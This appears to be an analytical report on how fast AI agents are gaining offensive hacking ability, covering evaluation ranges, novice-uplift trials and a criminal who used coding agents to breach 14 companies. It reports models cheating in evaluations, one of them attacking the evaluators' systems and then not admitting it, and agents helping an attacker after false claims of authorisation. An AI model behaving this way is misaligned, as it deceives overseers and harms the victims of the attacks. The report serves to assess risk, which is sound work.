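In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack on the company network. In AISI's evaluation, it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. It didn't finish the Cooling Tower range because it got stuck in the ordinary computer systems there, so the result is little evidence of how well it can attack industrial equipment.

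AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May, reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the company network in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. No model had completed Cooling Tower before. In the same report, GPT-5.5 completed the company network in 3 of 10 attempts.

Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. A model that succeeds three times in ten could have a true rate anywhere from 7% to 65%, and one that succeeds six times could have a rate from 26% to 88%. The two versions of Mythos Preview may therefore differ less on the company network than their scores suggest.

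By the summer, four publicly released closed models had completed the company network, according to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026). The best two did so in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts, and the strongest American models reached step 28.5 on average. A range stops being useful for comparing models once the best ones usually finish it. In July 2026, AISI was trying out a new range on seven models (AISI, *Incident Report*, 2026).

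The token budget mattered a great deal. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed the attack on the company network with fewer than 30 million tokens. Stopping every run at 10 million would have wrongly suggested that none of them could do it.

These results support the claim that an agent can combine working tools into a successful attack, at least when experts have left a route through the network. They don't show that it can do so without expertise, because the model had considerable expertise itself. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which AISI associates with ten or more years of experience. The person who starts such a run needs much less knowledge, but in these tests somebody had already obtained access to the network and switched off the usual filters.

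### How fast the models are improving

AISI has only two ranges, so it measures the speed of progress with a larger set of narrow tasks. It estimates how long a human expert would need for each task. It has timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relies on experts' estimates for the rest. From a model's success rates, AISI then calculates the model's time horizon, which is the length of task it would complete 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a time horizon of 16 minutes when it could use 2.5 million tokens per task.

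If the horizon doubles every d months, it grows in a year by a factor of

2^(12/d).

In November 2025, AISI estimated the doubling time d at 8 months, or almost threefold growth per year. In February 2026, it revised the estimate to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth per year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. The February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. Data from METR, a research non-profit, imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks in general.

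The latest horizons are much less certain because the tasks are no longer hard enough for the models. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with the small budget, so these results don't show where it would begin to fail.

The token budget also affects the trend. AISI found that the tokens an agent needs grow roughly in proportion to the time a skilled human needs, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the horizon of the best models from about 2 hours to about 14, and made the trend for models released over the past year about 60% steeper. The 14-hour figure is partly an extrapolation, because it exceeds the longest task in the set as AISI described it in May. The safest conclusion is that the horizon has been doubling in well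 under a year, whichever budget AISI uses.

### Attempts to cheat

A model can also get the flag by cheating, which AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines as using a shortcut that is outside the scope of the task or against its rules. Some models searched the internet for published solutions. Others attacked a system that wasn't the target, such as the one they were running on, or probed the evaluation software for the answer.

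Every model that AISI checked for this behaviour tried it at least some of the time, without any prompting. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* lists the rates:

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

More capable models didn't cheat more often. The true rates may be higher, since another language model checked for cheating and could have missed cases. AISI's staff also read the records of its published capability tests by hand, and to their knowledge no successful cheating has inflated the reported scores. The reported range completions are therefore probably valid, though the reviewers could have missed cheating they didn't recognise. When AISI asked the models about their cheating, they didn't reliably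 admit to it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time.

In one case, AISI had set up a task incorrectly, so that no legitimate solution existed. The model wrote a program and ran it on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert, but the model got no information and did no damage.

If the checker tests only for the right flag, an agent can succeed by cheating, without learning anything about the intended attack. A criminal might not mind an agent that ignores the rules, since a shortcut into a real network is as good as the planned route. But looking up a published solution, one of the more common ways to cheat, wouldn't work against a company whose network nobody has written about.

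### Networks full of dead ends

AISI's ranges have a prepared route, but most machines in a real company lead nowhere useful to an attacker. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce these dead ends in *AGENTCYBERRANGE*, a benchmark with two parts. The first contains 110 flaws in 15 real web applications. Of these, 18 were zero-days, 56 were already public, and the researchers planted the other 36. The second has eight company-like networks with 156 internal machines, of which 43 belong to an attack route and 113 are decoys.

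The researchers, at Fudan University in China, tested six models in general-purpose programming agents. Each agent had up to two hours per task, standard security tools and a few extra ones that the researchers had chosen from their own experience, along with short instructions for using them. GPT-5.5 in Codex did best on both parts:

| Information given to GPT-5.5 | Web flaws exploited | Success on internal networks |
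|---|---|---|
| Only the starting address | 16.1% | 31.7% |
| Detailed hints | 33.0% | 46.3% |

The hints for web applications named the vulnerable pages and the type of flaw on each. The hints for networks included a map and specific weaknesses. Even with this help, the best agent failed more than half the time on both parts. Earlier studies of web tasks disagreed about whether agents mainly fail to recognise flaws or to exploit them. Here both problems were large, since the hints doubled the success rate on web flaws but two thirds remained unsolved.

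Agents without hints often failed because they explored poorly. GPT-5.5 found 35% of the web flaws that were two interactions away from the first page, but only 11% of those six away. On the internal networks, agents wasted many steps on machines with no exploitable flaw, whereas an experienced tester would have judged which ones were worth the effort. One agent took over a company's internal wiki but didn't search it for the passwords that would have opened the next system.

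Retrying helped on these networks as well. In one attempt, GPT-5.5 tried a ready-made exploit against a messaging server and failed, but in another it wrote its own exploit and captured the machine. GPT-5.5's score on internal networks rose from 31.7% to 43.9% when Liu and colleagues counted a success in any of three attempts.

GPT-6 Astra has done better on a different test, Irregular's CyScenarioBench, which consists of multi-stage attacks where the agent has to plan, adapt and recover when a step fails. Astra succeeded 59% of the time on average, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It succeeded at least once on 9 of the 10 scenarios, so it had the necessary skills for most of them but couldn't apply them every time. To an attacker who can retry freely, succeeding at least once matters more than the average success rate.

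### Protective software

Retrying is less attractive on a defended network. *Autonomous Adversary* (Mamun, Gaber and colleagues, May 2026) tested agents on a Windows network with endpoint protection, software on each computer that blocks suspicious programs. The network used Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing a company's accounts and permissions. The agents started on one computer and had to reach a protected file on another.

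The researchers tested five models on a nine-step attack and four of them on a harder ten-step one. In one of three modes, an expert wrote the plan and the agent carried it out. In the other two, the agent planned for itself, with or without a structured task list. With the expert's plan, three of the five models completed all nine steps of the easier attack, but no model completed more than six of the ten steps in the harder one.

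The results without an expert's plan are hard to compare with these because each model wrote its own task list and was scored on the percentage it completed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 16 of its 20 tasks, but one of the four it failed was reaching the target. Claude Opus 4.5 failed only one of its 20 tasks, obtaining an administrator's credentials, and still got the file by another route. The scores are also the best of several runs, so a typical run would have scored lower.

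Still, the expert's plan clearly helped with the easier attack, which is evidence that human expertise was useful to the models of late 2025. It may be less useful now. The longest run used about 1.25 million tokens, an eightieth of what AISI allows on its ranges, and none of the models was as strong as Mythos Preview.

The logs also show that the agents relied heavily on retrying. In one successful run, an agent needed four attempts to prepare the first computer, which included switching off its protection. Another needed nine attempts to install one program. In a third run, the agent tried fifteen times to obtain an administrator's credentials and never succeeded. Mamun and colleagues attribute most failures to faulty commands, an unstable environment and mistakes with credentials. The protective software was an obstacle, but the researchers don't describe anybody watching the network,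 so the agents lost only time and tokens when these attempts failed.

### Defenders who respond

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (April 2026), Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues ran an attacking agent against several simulated networks, first undefended and then defended by other language-model agents. The defenders could fix flaws, watch for intruders and respond during the attack.

| Simulated network | Attacker's result without a defender | Attacker's result with a defender |
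|---|---|---|
| Small company network (6 machines) | All flags | No flags |
| Larger company network (30 machines) | All flags | No flags |
| Military intelligence exercise | All 16 machines | No machines |
| Company exercise | 11 machines | About 6 machines |

The results for the two company networks in the first rows come from the best defensive strategy. In the last exercise, the defender also slowed the attacker by a factor of three. In the summary, the attacker's success ranges from 41% to 100% without defenders and from 0% to 55% with them. The 55% appears to be six machines out of the eleven that the attacker captured without defenders, so the two ranges don't measure quite the same thing.

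Some of these large effects may be due more to repairs than to catching intruders. On the first two networks, one defensive strategy gave a single agent full control of every machine, and defending agents typically finished their first round of repairs within 15 minutes. Researchers had planted the flaws, so a defender who fixed them early could remove the attacker's only route. In a real company, a flaw may be in an old system that nobody is willing to risk changing.

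The researchers, most of whom work at the security firm Alias Robotics, also tested the firm's own small model, alias2-mini, as an automated defender. In the company exercise, it detected the attacker ten times faster than Claude Opus 4.6 did. But it didn't change the stolen passwords, and it locked itself out of the system. The attacker took 11 of the 13 machines, the same number as with no defender.

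### Why a defender makes retrying less useful

As calculated earlier, retrying helps much less when a failure can end the attack. On a defended network, a burst of failed logins or a blocked program may reveal the intruder. For the program that needed nine attempts to install, if each of the eight failures had a one-in-ten chance of alerting a defender, the agent would have only about a 43% chance (0.9^8) of completing that step unnoticed.

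The defender can also change the network, for example by resetting a password or closing a flaw. The agent still has a checker, but the problem being checked has changed, so what the agent learned from its earlier failures may be wrong.

A larger token budget should help less under these conditions, but it should still help. AISI notes that agents can use tokens for reasoning and planning as well as for carrying out steps. A model could think longer and act less often, which would make it harder to detect. The published curves don't separate the two uses, so they can't show how much of the gain would remain.

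The agent may also get no feedback on whether it has been noticed, and so have no reason to change what it is doing. In some of the Fudan networks, antivirus software deleted the agents' malicious files. The agents could see this, so they altered the files and quickly got back in. They were much worse at avoiding detection. They repeatedly attacked honeypots, which are fake systems that exist only to reveal intruders, and triggered warnings in the logs.

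This may be why models have improved so little at avoiding detection. On Irregular's short tasks, Astra scored 100% on simulated network attacks and 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 94% and 85% for Sol. On evasion, Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%. The three areas have only 22 tasks in total, so the evasion scores are based on few examples, and Irregular doesn't explain why they are so close. But the results are consistent with agents improving fastest where they can test their own work. AISI found a similar pattern outside security, where extra computation helped little on tasks with weak feedback.

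None of this protects a company that doesn't read its logs. An attacker can also try many companies instead of retrying against one. At $85 per run, an attacker who succeeded against one company in fifty would spend about $4,250 on computation per success. The attacker would first need access to all fifty networks, which the agent is given at the start in the ranges, but stopping 49 of 50 attacks would not make this kind of crime unprofitable.

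### How far open models lag behind

The best results so far come from closed models, which people can use only through the company that made them. In the comparison by AISI and CAISI, the testers switched off the American companies' safeguards. An attacker can run an open-weight model without such safeguards, and can often undo the training that makes it refuse harmful requests.

AISI measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model it had tested by July 2026, did about as well on narrow tasks as the best closed models released four months earlier. On the ranges, it matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. For open models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months. AISI gives the range comparison less weight because it has few ranges. It also can't tell whether open models stall on a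 range because they lack a particular hacking skill or because they can't keep a long attack going.

Open models are also cheaper. A run with 100 million tokens cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. But DeepSeek V4-Pro was a much weaker attacker and did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the company network.

The estimate of four to seven months covers a period before the largest recent improvement in closed models, and AISI warns that open models may not match that improvement as quickly. The first evidence came within weeks, from Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. According to CAISI, it completed the attack on the company network in 1 of 10 attempts, about three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. But one success in ten attempts could be luck. On average, Kimi K3 reached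 step 17, close to the 16 steps that Opus 4.6 had averaged, and by that measure it was about five months behind closed models. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

The gap was wider for writing exploits. On the 41 browser flaws in ExploitBench, Kimi K3 never got as far as running its own code, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20. Someone with an open model could therefore have a small chance of taking over a weakly defended network once inside. They would still have to find a way in, and would probably need somebody else's exploits for well-protected software.

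## Novices with chatbots and with agents: the two RAND studies

Researchers who knew what they were doing set up all the attacks on simulated networks. To find out whether the human needs expertise, somebody has to put novices at the keyboard. The usual measure is uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with AI than without it:

uplift = share who finish with AI − share who finish without AI.

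If 48% of participants finish with AI and 30% finish without it, the uplift is 18 percentage points. Researchers have to assign access to the AI at random, because people who choose to use it may already be more skilled or more determined.

RAND, an American non-profit research organisation, ran a trial of this kind with chatbots. A few months later, some of the same researchers gave the challenges to agents and got almost the opposite result.

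### The trial with chatbots

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which AISI commissioned. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted three attack chains, each a series of linked questions leading to a complete attack. The chains covered network operations, attacks on operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. Participants ranged from novices to technical people, some of whom had a background in security.

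Half of the participants could use leading AI models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the other half had no AI. The first group used the models as chatbots, getting advice from them and doing the work themselves.

In general, AI made no statistically significant difference to whether people completed a chain, whatever their skill level. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, completion rates were higher with AI, by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technical participants.

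AI may have helped even though the result wasn't statistically significant. RAND found an 18-point difference, but the group sizes and completion rates in this example are hypothetical. Suppose that 48% of 40 novices with AI finished, compared with 30% of 40 without. The 95% confidence interval would run from about −3 to +39 points, so the data would fit anything from slight harm to a very large benefit. Detecting an 18-point uplift reliably would take about 110 people in each group.

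The comparison between novices and technical participants is even less certain. With groups of the same size, the 13-point gap between the two uplifts would have a margin of error of about 30 points. Aguirre and colleagues suggest that AI may be narrowing differences in skill, as other studies have found, but they call their evidence limited.

If nobody finishes a harder chain, the measured uplift is zero even if the AI got people most of the way. The trial shows that the chatbots of 2025 didn't get novices to the end of a difficult attack in eight hours. To see how close the novices came, the researchers would also have to look at the separate questions in each chain.

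### Getting started and getting further

The uplift for novices was strongest on the first questions. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people enough basic skill or motivation to get started. They contrast it with "execution" uplift, which would improve performance on every question.

The difference matters more as attacks get longer. Suppose that half of novices get past the first question and that those who do have an 80% chance on each later one. AI could help in either of two ways:

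| Help from AI | Finish 5 questions | Finish 10 questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 7% |
| Onboarding: 90% pass the first question | 37% | 12% |
| Execution: 90% chance on each later question | 33% | 19% |

Onboarding help multiplies the number of finishers by 1.8 however long the chain is, while the benefit of execution help grows with every question. If AI mainly helped people start, that would help explain why it did little for them on the harder chains.

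Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI than without it and technical participants were 1.4 times faster, but neither difference was statistically significant. If AI enabled some slower people to finish who would otherwise have given up, these figures understate the time it saved.

Refusals also slowed people down. The models refused at least one request from half of the people who had AI, and 40% of those people (about 16, or one in five of the AI group) needed three or more follow-up messages. An attacker using an open-weight model without safeguards would avoid this delay. Refusals are unlikely to explain the failures on the harder chains, because nearly everyone in the half who met no refusals failed too. Some of them may have met none only because they never got far enough to ask for anything sensitive.

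### The same challenges with an agent

In the follow-up, published by RAND in June 2026, Sperisen and colleagues gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, and model fees for all of them totaled less than $20. The researchers used simple prompts with no meaningful security knowledge, and stepped in only when a process hung.

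They conclude that attacks once beyond novices, and even fairly technical users, are now within reach of anyone who can install Claude Code. They also expect that unskilled attackers will very soon be able to exploit many unpatched systems, if they can't already. Such attackers used to depend on malicious code prepared by someone more skilled, but an agent can now write it on request.

The result is striking, but we can't infer a reliable success rate from "solved every challenge". An agent that solves three chains in three attempts could still have a true success rate as low as 29% on such chains. That would be a serious weakness in a product, but it would matter much less in an attack on a passive target, since five attempts at that rate give an 82% chance of at least one success.

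In at least one run, a model used progress that a different model had already made on the target, which saved it time and money. The reported times and costs are therefore somewhat lower than they would have been if every run had started with a fresh target. Sperisen and colleagues warn that an agent could do the same in a company that hasn't fully cleaned up after an earlier break-in.

### Newer models or code execution?

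The models in the second study were newer and could run commands themselves. RAND tested older models only as chatbots and newer models only as agents, so its results can't separate the effects of these two changes.

Data from a university competition fill part of this gap. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) studied 41 of the 95 participants in a 24-hour capture-the-flag contest with 17 new challenges. Participants could consult an assistant that ran Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.1 or Claude Haiku 3.5. The researchers also ran the same three models in four agents, without human help. Each agent had up to three attempts per challenge, with a larger budget each time.

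| Model | Commercial security agent | Claude Code | NYU agent | Cybench agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 12 of 17 | 11 | 7 | 3 |
| Opus 4.1 | 10 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Haiku 3.5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The best agent scored enough points to place second among the human teams, running for about four hours and costing less than $100. Opus 4.1 is the most useful model for comparison because RAND's participants could use it too. It solved eight challenges in Claude Code, while 85% of the people with little experience of either security or AI solved at most one.

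People often contributed little when they worked with the assistant. They typically ran a suggested command at once and pasted back the output, with a median delay of 23 seconds, and they rejected fewer than 1% of suggestions after reading them. The person who wrote the challenges reviewed some of the logs and described such users as an interface between the AI and the computer. An agent runs commands and reads the output itself, faster than a person does.

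The kind of access also matters. The two agents on the left of the table could install software and run any command. With Sonnet 4.5, they solved far more challenges than the other two, which had fixed sets of tools or special commands that the model may not have known well. But no agent solved more than three challenges with Haiku 3.5, so a high score required both a good model and unrestricted use of a computer.

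*AI In Cybersecurity Education* (Xi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern from an international student competition in 2025. Teams that used autonomous agents, with or without human guidance, completed more of the challenges that required repeated testing and tool use than teams that steered a model by hand. However, the teams chose how to work and the scoring gave extra credit for autonomy, so stronger teams may have preferred agents.

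There is also evidence that newer models account for part of the change. According to Black Hat MEA's *Have AI agents moved from assistants to autonomous hackers?*, the security company Forescout found that 93% of the models it tested in 2025 failed at writing exploits. In its 2026 tests, half of the models wrote a simple exploit on their own, and two, including Opus 4.6, completed a harder one. But the best models of 2025 needed a lot of human help, so Forescout's comparison may have the same problem as RAND's.

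The pace of improvement gives a rough idea of how much of the difference between the two studies comes from the newer model. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports an estimate by the research firm Lyptus that the length of security task a model can complete has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. RAND's newest chatbots date from August 2025 and Opus 4.6 from February 2026, so the newer model should manage tasks about twice as long. That gain is large but probably not enough to turn near-total failure into success on every challenge. Much of the difference therefore seems to come from letting the model work without a human, though nobody has published results for the older models working alone on RAND's chains.

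### Researchers at the keyboard

Researchers, not novices, ran the retest. They kept security knowledge out of their prompts, which is the right way to test whether the instructions need expertise. But a user also has to install the agent, notice when it has stopped making progress and decide whether to keep going.

This probably doesn't weaken the conclusion much for a user with some technical experience, because restarting a hung process takes general computer skills rather than knowledge of security, and a chatbot can explain how to install the software. It could matter a good deal for someone who has never used a command line. RAND's own trial suggests that novices often need help to get started, and a researcher who knows that a challenge has a solution is less likely to give up.

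An agent may be easier for a novice to use than a chatbot in one respect. In the university competition, 91% of the errors caused by safeguards occurred in the logs of people with little AI experience, and Tang and colleagues attribute many of these errors to how users phrased their requests. The autonomous agents didn't run into the same refusals. A novice who uses an agent writes one request instead of dozens, and the agent works out the remaining steps.

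But safeguards have changed since the retest. According to Booz Allen's *Cyber Weapon Index*, every leading US model provider tested now restricts autonomous attacks through refusals, screening or special authorisation. A novice with an ordinary account might therefore not be able to repeat the retest with a current US model. The restrictions don't cover open-weight models from other countries, such as Kimi K3, which attempted every attack that CAISI gave it.

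The targets were passive in both studies, so this can't explain why the agents did so much better than the people, but it does limit how far the result applies to real companies. The best models now complete undefended ranges as well, and Sperisen and colleagues argue that tests need active defenders who can detect and counter an attack. A novice with an agent may be at a particular disadvantage against such defenders, because somebody has to recognise the signs that the attack has been discovered and call it off. The chains also gave everyone a target and a goal, whereas the low-skilled attacker who breached 14 companies had to find his own.

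The missing experiment is a trial that gives novices an agent. Ideally, it would randomly assign them to an older or a newer model, and to a chatbot or an agent. Fifteen people in each group would usually be enough to detect a large difference, such as 5% finishing with a chatbot and 60% with an agent.

### How novices delegate

The competition logs also show what goes wrong when inexperienced people hand work to a model. Before the contest, 80% of participants expected to work with the model by trial and error, but they most often pasted in the whole challenge and asked the model to solve it.

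People with little AI experience succeeded in 27% of their tasks, compared with 62% for experienced users, who more often broke problems into steps. Participants who knew security also gave the assistant information it couldn't access. For example, one strong team pointed out that a server seemed to be delaying its replies on purpose. Novices with too little context to offer sometimes spent a long time refining an approach that could never work.

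The weakest teams often asked for the same complete solution again and again. This succeeded 13% of the time, about half the usual rate for novices, and Tang and colleagues compare it to playing a slot machine. The low rate doesn't prove that repeating a request does harm, since people mostly repeat requests on problems they have already failed to solve. But users stayed in the same conversation, where each new answer followed on from earlier mistakes, so the attempts weren't independent and users lost much of the benefit that retrying should bring.

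Among participants with little security expertise but much AI experience, 64% reached middling or high scores. Tang and colleagues infer that skill with AI can partly make up for missing security knowledge. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. The percentages are consistent with a group of only eleven people, and the researchers measured AI experience by how many security challenges a person said they had solved with AI, so anyone who scored high on that measure had already practised the kind of task the contest set.

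One participant with no experience in any of the subjects solved several challenges and finished second among the complete beginners. This person kept asking the assistant to explain things, then used the answers to give it better tasks. They said afterwards that their greatest difficulty was not knowing what to ask.

Human expertise helped the best agent too. It had failed on five of the 17 challenges. Its developers went back to these with a person watching and solved two, which would have put the agent in first place. In one case, the agent had used up its budget trying to run a program that needed a screen on a computer that didn't have one. A person who knew how to take programs apart told it to study the code instead, supplied a file that the firewall had blocked, and asked it to look more widely through the program.

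So human skill still helped when a model got stuck, but the agents reached second place without it. Novices' poor delegation is mostly evidence about assistants that depend on their users. Novices in the contest made no progress when they simply asked a model to solve the problem, yet RAND's researchers typed much the same request into Claude Code.

### What skill adds in competitions

The *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report* is the largest published comparison of teams with and without AI. It comes from Hack The Box, a company that runs security competitions and sells training, and covers a three-day contest with 36 challenges in November 2025. Of the 120 teams that used AI agents under human supervision, 87 solved at least one challenge, compared with 441 of the 958 teams without AI.

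| Teams compared | Solve rate of AI teams relative to human teams | Speed of AI teams relative to human teams |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.2 times | 43% faster |
| Top 25% | 2.84 times | not reported |
| Top 10% | 2.3 times | 186% faster |
| Top 5% | 1.69 times | 312% faster |

The AI teams' advantage in solved challenges is smaller among stronger teams, which fits the idea that AI helps weaker teams most. But their advantage in speed is larger there, so skilled people also gain a lot. The best human team solved all 36 challenges, and the best AI team solved 32.

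Hack The Box calculated the figure of 3.2 by dividing the AI teams' solve rate by the human teams' for each challenge and then averaging the results. This method can make the advantage look larger than most teams would notice. For example, if the rates were 40% and 20% on an easy challenge, and 5% and 1% on a hard one, the ratios would be 2 and 5, with an average of 3.5, but the AI teams would have solved only 2.1 times as many challenges per team.

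The results for weaker teams are also unclear. SecurityBrief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that low-ranked AI teams were 12.5% slower than similar human teams and often got stuck in unproductive loops. Hack The Box blames poor supervision and unfamiliarity with the tools. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes AI teams as slightly slower among all teams that solved at least one challenge, but Hack The Box's briefing says they were 43% faster.

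More fundamentally, the teams were not randomly assigned. A team that had connected an agent to the contest's systems already had some technical skill, so the comparison probably overstates how much AI would help a novice. The top 5% of AI teams also consisted of only six teams.

Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* adds data from a 2026 contest for company security teams. Seventeen of the top 25 teams had registered an account for an AI agent, compared with 16 of the next 75. The company acknowledges that this doesn't prove the agents caused the better results. It also concludes that AI is most valuable to people who already understand the problem. That may be true, but the company trains such people and so has a commercial interest in saying so. Even if experts gain the most from AI, novices could still gain enough to carry out attacks they couldn't before, which is the claim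 about them.

### An exploit by morning

RAND's chains were hard for people, but a model that can solve them may still be unable to write the most difficult exploits. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe how Anthropic's models attacked flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine. Opus 4.6, one of the models in RAND's retest, produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. The retest is therefore weak evidence about whether novices could attack a modern browser with the models available to them in the spring of 2026.

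The anecdote about Anthropic engineers without formal security training comes from the same page. They asked Mythos Preview to find flaws that would let an attacker run code on a machine remotely, and got a working exploit overnight. Anthropic doesn't say how many engineers took part or what software they attacked.

Carlini and colleagues describe a simple method that Anthropic's own security researchers used with the model. The researchers put Claude Code in a closed environment with the target's source code and asked it in a short paragraph to find a flaw. To avoid repeated results, they pointed each copy of the agent at a different file, starting with those the model had ranked most promising. Another copy then checked whether the reported flaw was real and worth attention.

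Very little of this requires knowledge of a particular flaw. A program can confirm most memory errors automatically, and when Anthropic sent Firefox's developers 112 bugs that Opus 4.6 had found, every one was real. A novice could use the same kind of checker. Judging how serious a flaw is normally takes an expert, but professional reviewers who looked at 198 of the model's reports agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them.

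Money could be a greater obstacle than knowledge. The run that found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. The whole search took a thousand runs, cost just under $20,000, and produced several dozen other findings.

An expert attacker could still do things with such a model that a novice could not. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) argues that Mythos is probably weakest on software that differs from its training data, such as industrial control systems, medical device software and the custom systems of regional banks. Someone who knows one of these fields could apply the model's general reasoning to systems it would handle badly by itself. This is an argument rather than a test result, but it fits the earlier finding that agents do worst on rules specific to one website.

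## A low-skilled attacker who breached 14 companies

Nobody has published a trial that gives novices an agent, but one criminal left detailed records of his work with two, Claude Code and Codex. In June 2026, the malware research group OALABS reported on more than 1,000 of his recovered sessions, along with evidence that he had broken into at least 14 companies. The case has no control group, and nobody had tested his skills beforehand. But he attacked real companies rather than prepared targets like those in RAND's tests.

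### How the logs came to light

OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* explains that the attacker had taken over a server belonging to a friend of OALABS and was using it to attack others. The friend copied the attacker's working directory before cleaning up the server. Because the attacker ran Claude and Codex on the server, the directory contained his prompts, the tools the agents used, the models' reasoning and any refusals. OALABS had so much material that it used Claude to write a program to help sort it.

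The attacker used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex, which were at least a generation old when OALABS wrote its report. Claude did almost all of the hacking.

He had stolen his copy of Claude Code from a developer who used it to design websites. According to the logs, he broke into the developer's server on 2 February 2026 and copied all of it two weeks later. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* reports that he kept other stolen copies of Claude, so he probably stole them routinely. If the copies were still linked to their owners' accounts, the owners were paying for his attacks and he could retry for free.

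### What he typed and what the agent did

According to SlashGear's *AI Let An Amateur Hacker Breach 14 Companies With Incredibly Simple Prompts*, the attacker pasted in a list of addresses and typed "recon this", an order to survey them. His prompts were vague and full of typing errors. The work was divided roughly like this:

| Stage | What the attacker did | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Survey | Supplied addresses and a two-word order | Found services reachable from the internet and looked up published flaws in them |
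| Break-in | Mostly left it to the agent | Wrote exploit code, ran it and checked that it had gained access |
| Theft | Mostly left it to the agent | Collected data and passwords, and wrote a report on each victim |
| Profit | Asked what the data was worth | Estimated values, ranked the victims and eventually listed ways to make money |

The exploits targeted publicly known flaws, so the agent had descriptions to work from. Claude Code with Opus 4.5 had also solved most of the web exercises in the study by Bouchari and colleagues, so it isn't surprising that it could exploit some real websites. But every exercise contained a planted flaw, and the attacker couldn't be sure that a company on his list had any flaw to exploit.

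The agent could test its own work in the first three stages but not in the last, so its estimates there were guesses. The logs contain no evidence that the attacker made any money. On one machine he found a wallet holding about 69.71 bitcoin, worth roughly $4 million, but he couldn't spend it because the file with the keys was encrypted.

### Where the agents refused

Claude's safeguards blocked nine requests and Codex's blocked one. False claims that the work was authorised often sufficed to get the agents to cooperate.

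Most of the blocks came when the attacker asked how to profit from the stolen data, which a professional tester would have no reason to ask. It is harder to tell from the technical work whether a crime is taking place, because testers also survey a company's systems and break into them, with the company's permission.

Ten blocks in more than 1,000 sessions is a refusal rate of less than 1%, but the real rate was probably higher. The stolen copy of Claude Code still contained sessions from the developer who had owned it, and a model has no reason to refuse work such as designing a website. OALABS describes the 1,000 sessions as the attacker's in one place and as the total it recovered in another, so the count may include the developer's. If half of them were the developer's, the refusal rate for the attacker's sessions would be about 2%, which is still very low. This rate isn't comparable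 with the one in RAND's trial, which counted people rather than sessions.

The researchers oppose stricter safeguards, arguing that they would hurt defenders more than attackers, who could switch to less restrictive models. They have a personal interest in this, since Claude repeatedly refused to help them build their log-sorting program. But AISI's results partly support them, because the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.5 on its simulated networks. Open models did badly, however, when Hacktron asked them to adapt an exploit to a particular website. An attacker who had to switch would probably breach fewer companies, but still some.

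### How unskilled was he?

OALABS concludes that the agent supplied much of the structure and technical execution that the attacker seemed to lack. The evidence for this is good but indirect.

Short prompts don't prove that an attacker lacks expertise, since an expert who trusts an agent might also type "recon this" to save time. The person's response when the agent gets stuck is better evidence, because an expert's later prompts would usually contain a diagnosis or a better idea. In many cases, this attacker gave Claude only vague instructions and let it fill in the gaps.

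He also failed to hide his identity. He asked Claude to help edit his CV, which contained his full name and location. SlashGear reports that OALABS first suspected he had planted the CV to mislead investigators, but later decided it was real. When he thought someone had broken into one of his own servers, he asked Claude to investigate and thereby confirmed his home internet address. These were serious mistakes, but hiding and hacking are different skills, and skilled programmers make such mistakes too.

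However, he was probably not a complete beginner. He could manage several remote servers, copy an entire agent installation from one to another and get it running again. An agent may have helped him with this too. Still, he resembles RAND's technical participants without security training at least as much as he resembles someone who has never used a command line.

### Fourteen out of how many?

The case shows that an attacker who seems to have had little security expertise could use ordinary programming agents to break into real companies. It doesn't show how often such attacks succeed, because the count of 14 companies leaves out any failed attempts.

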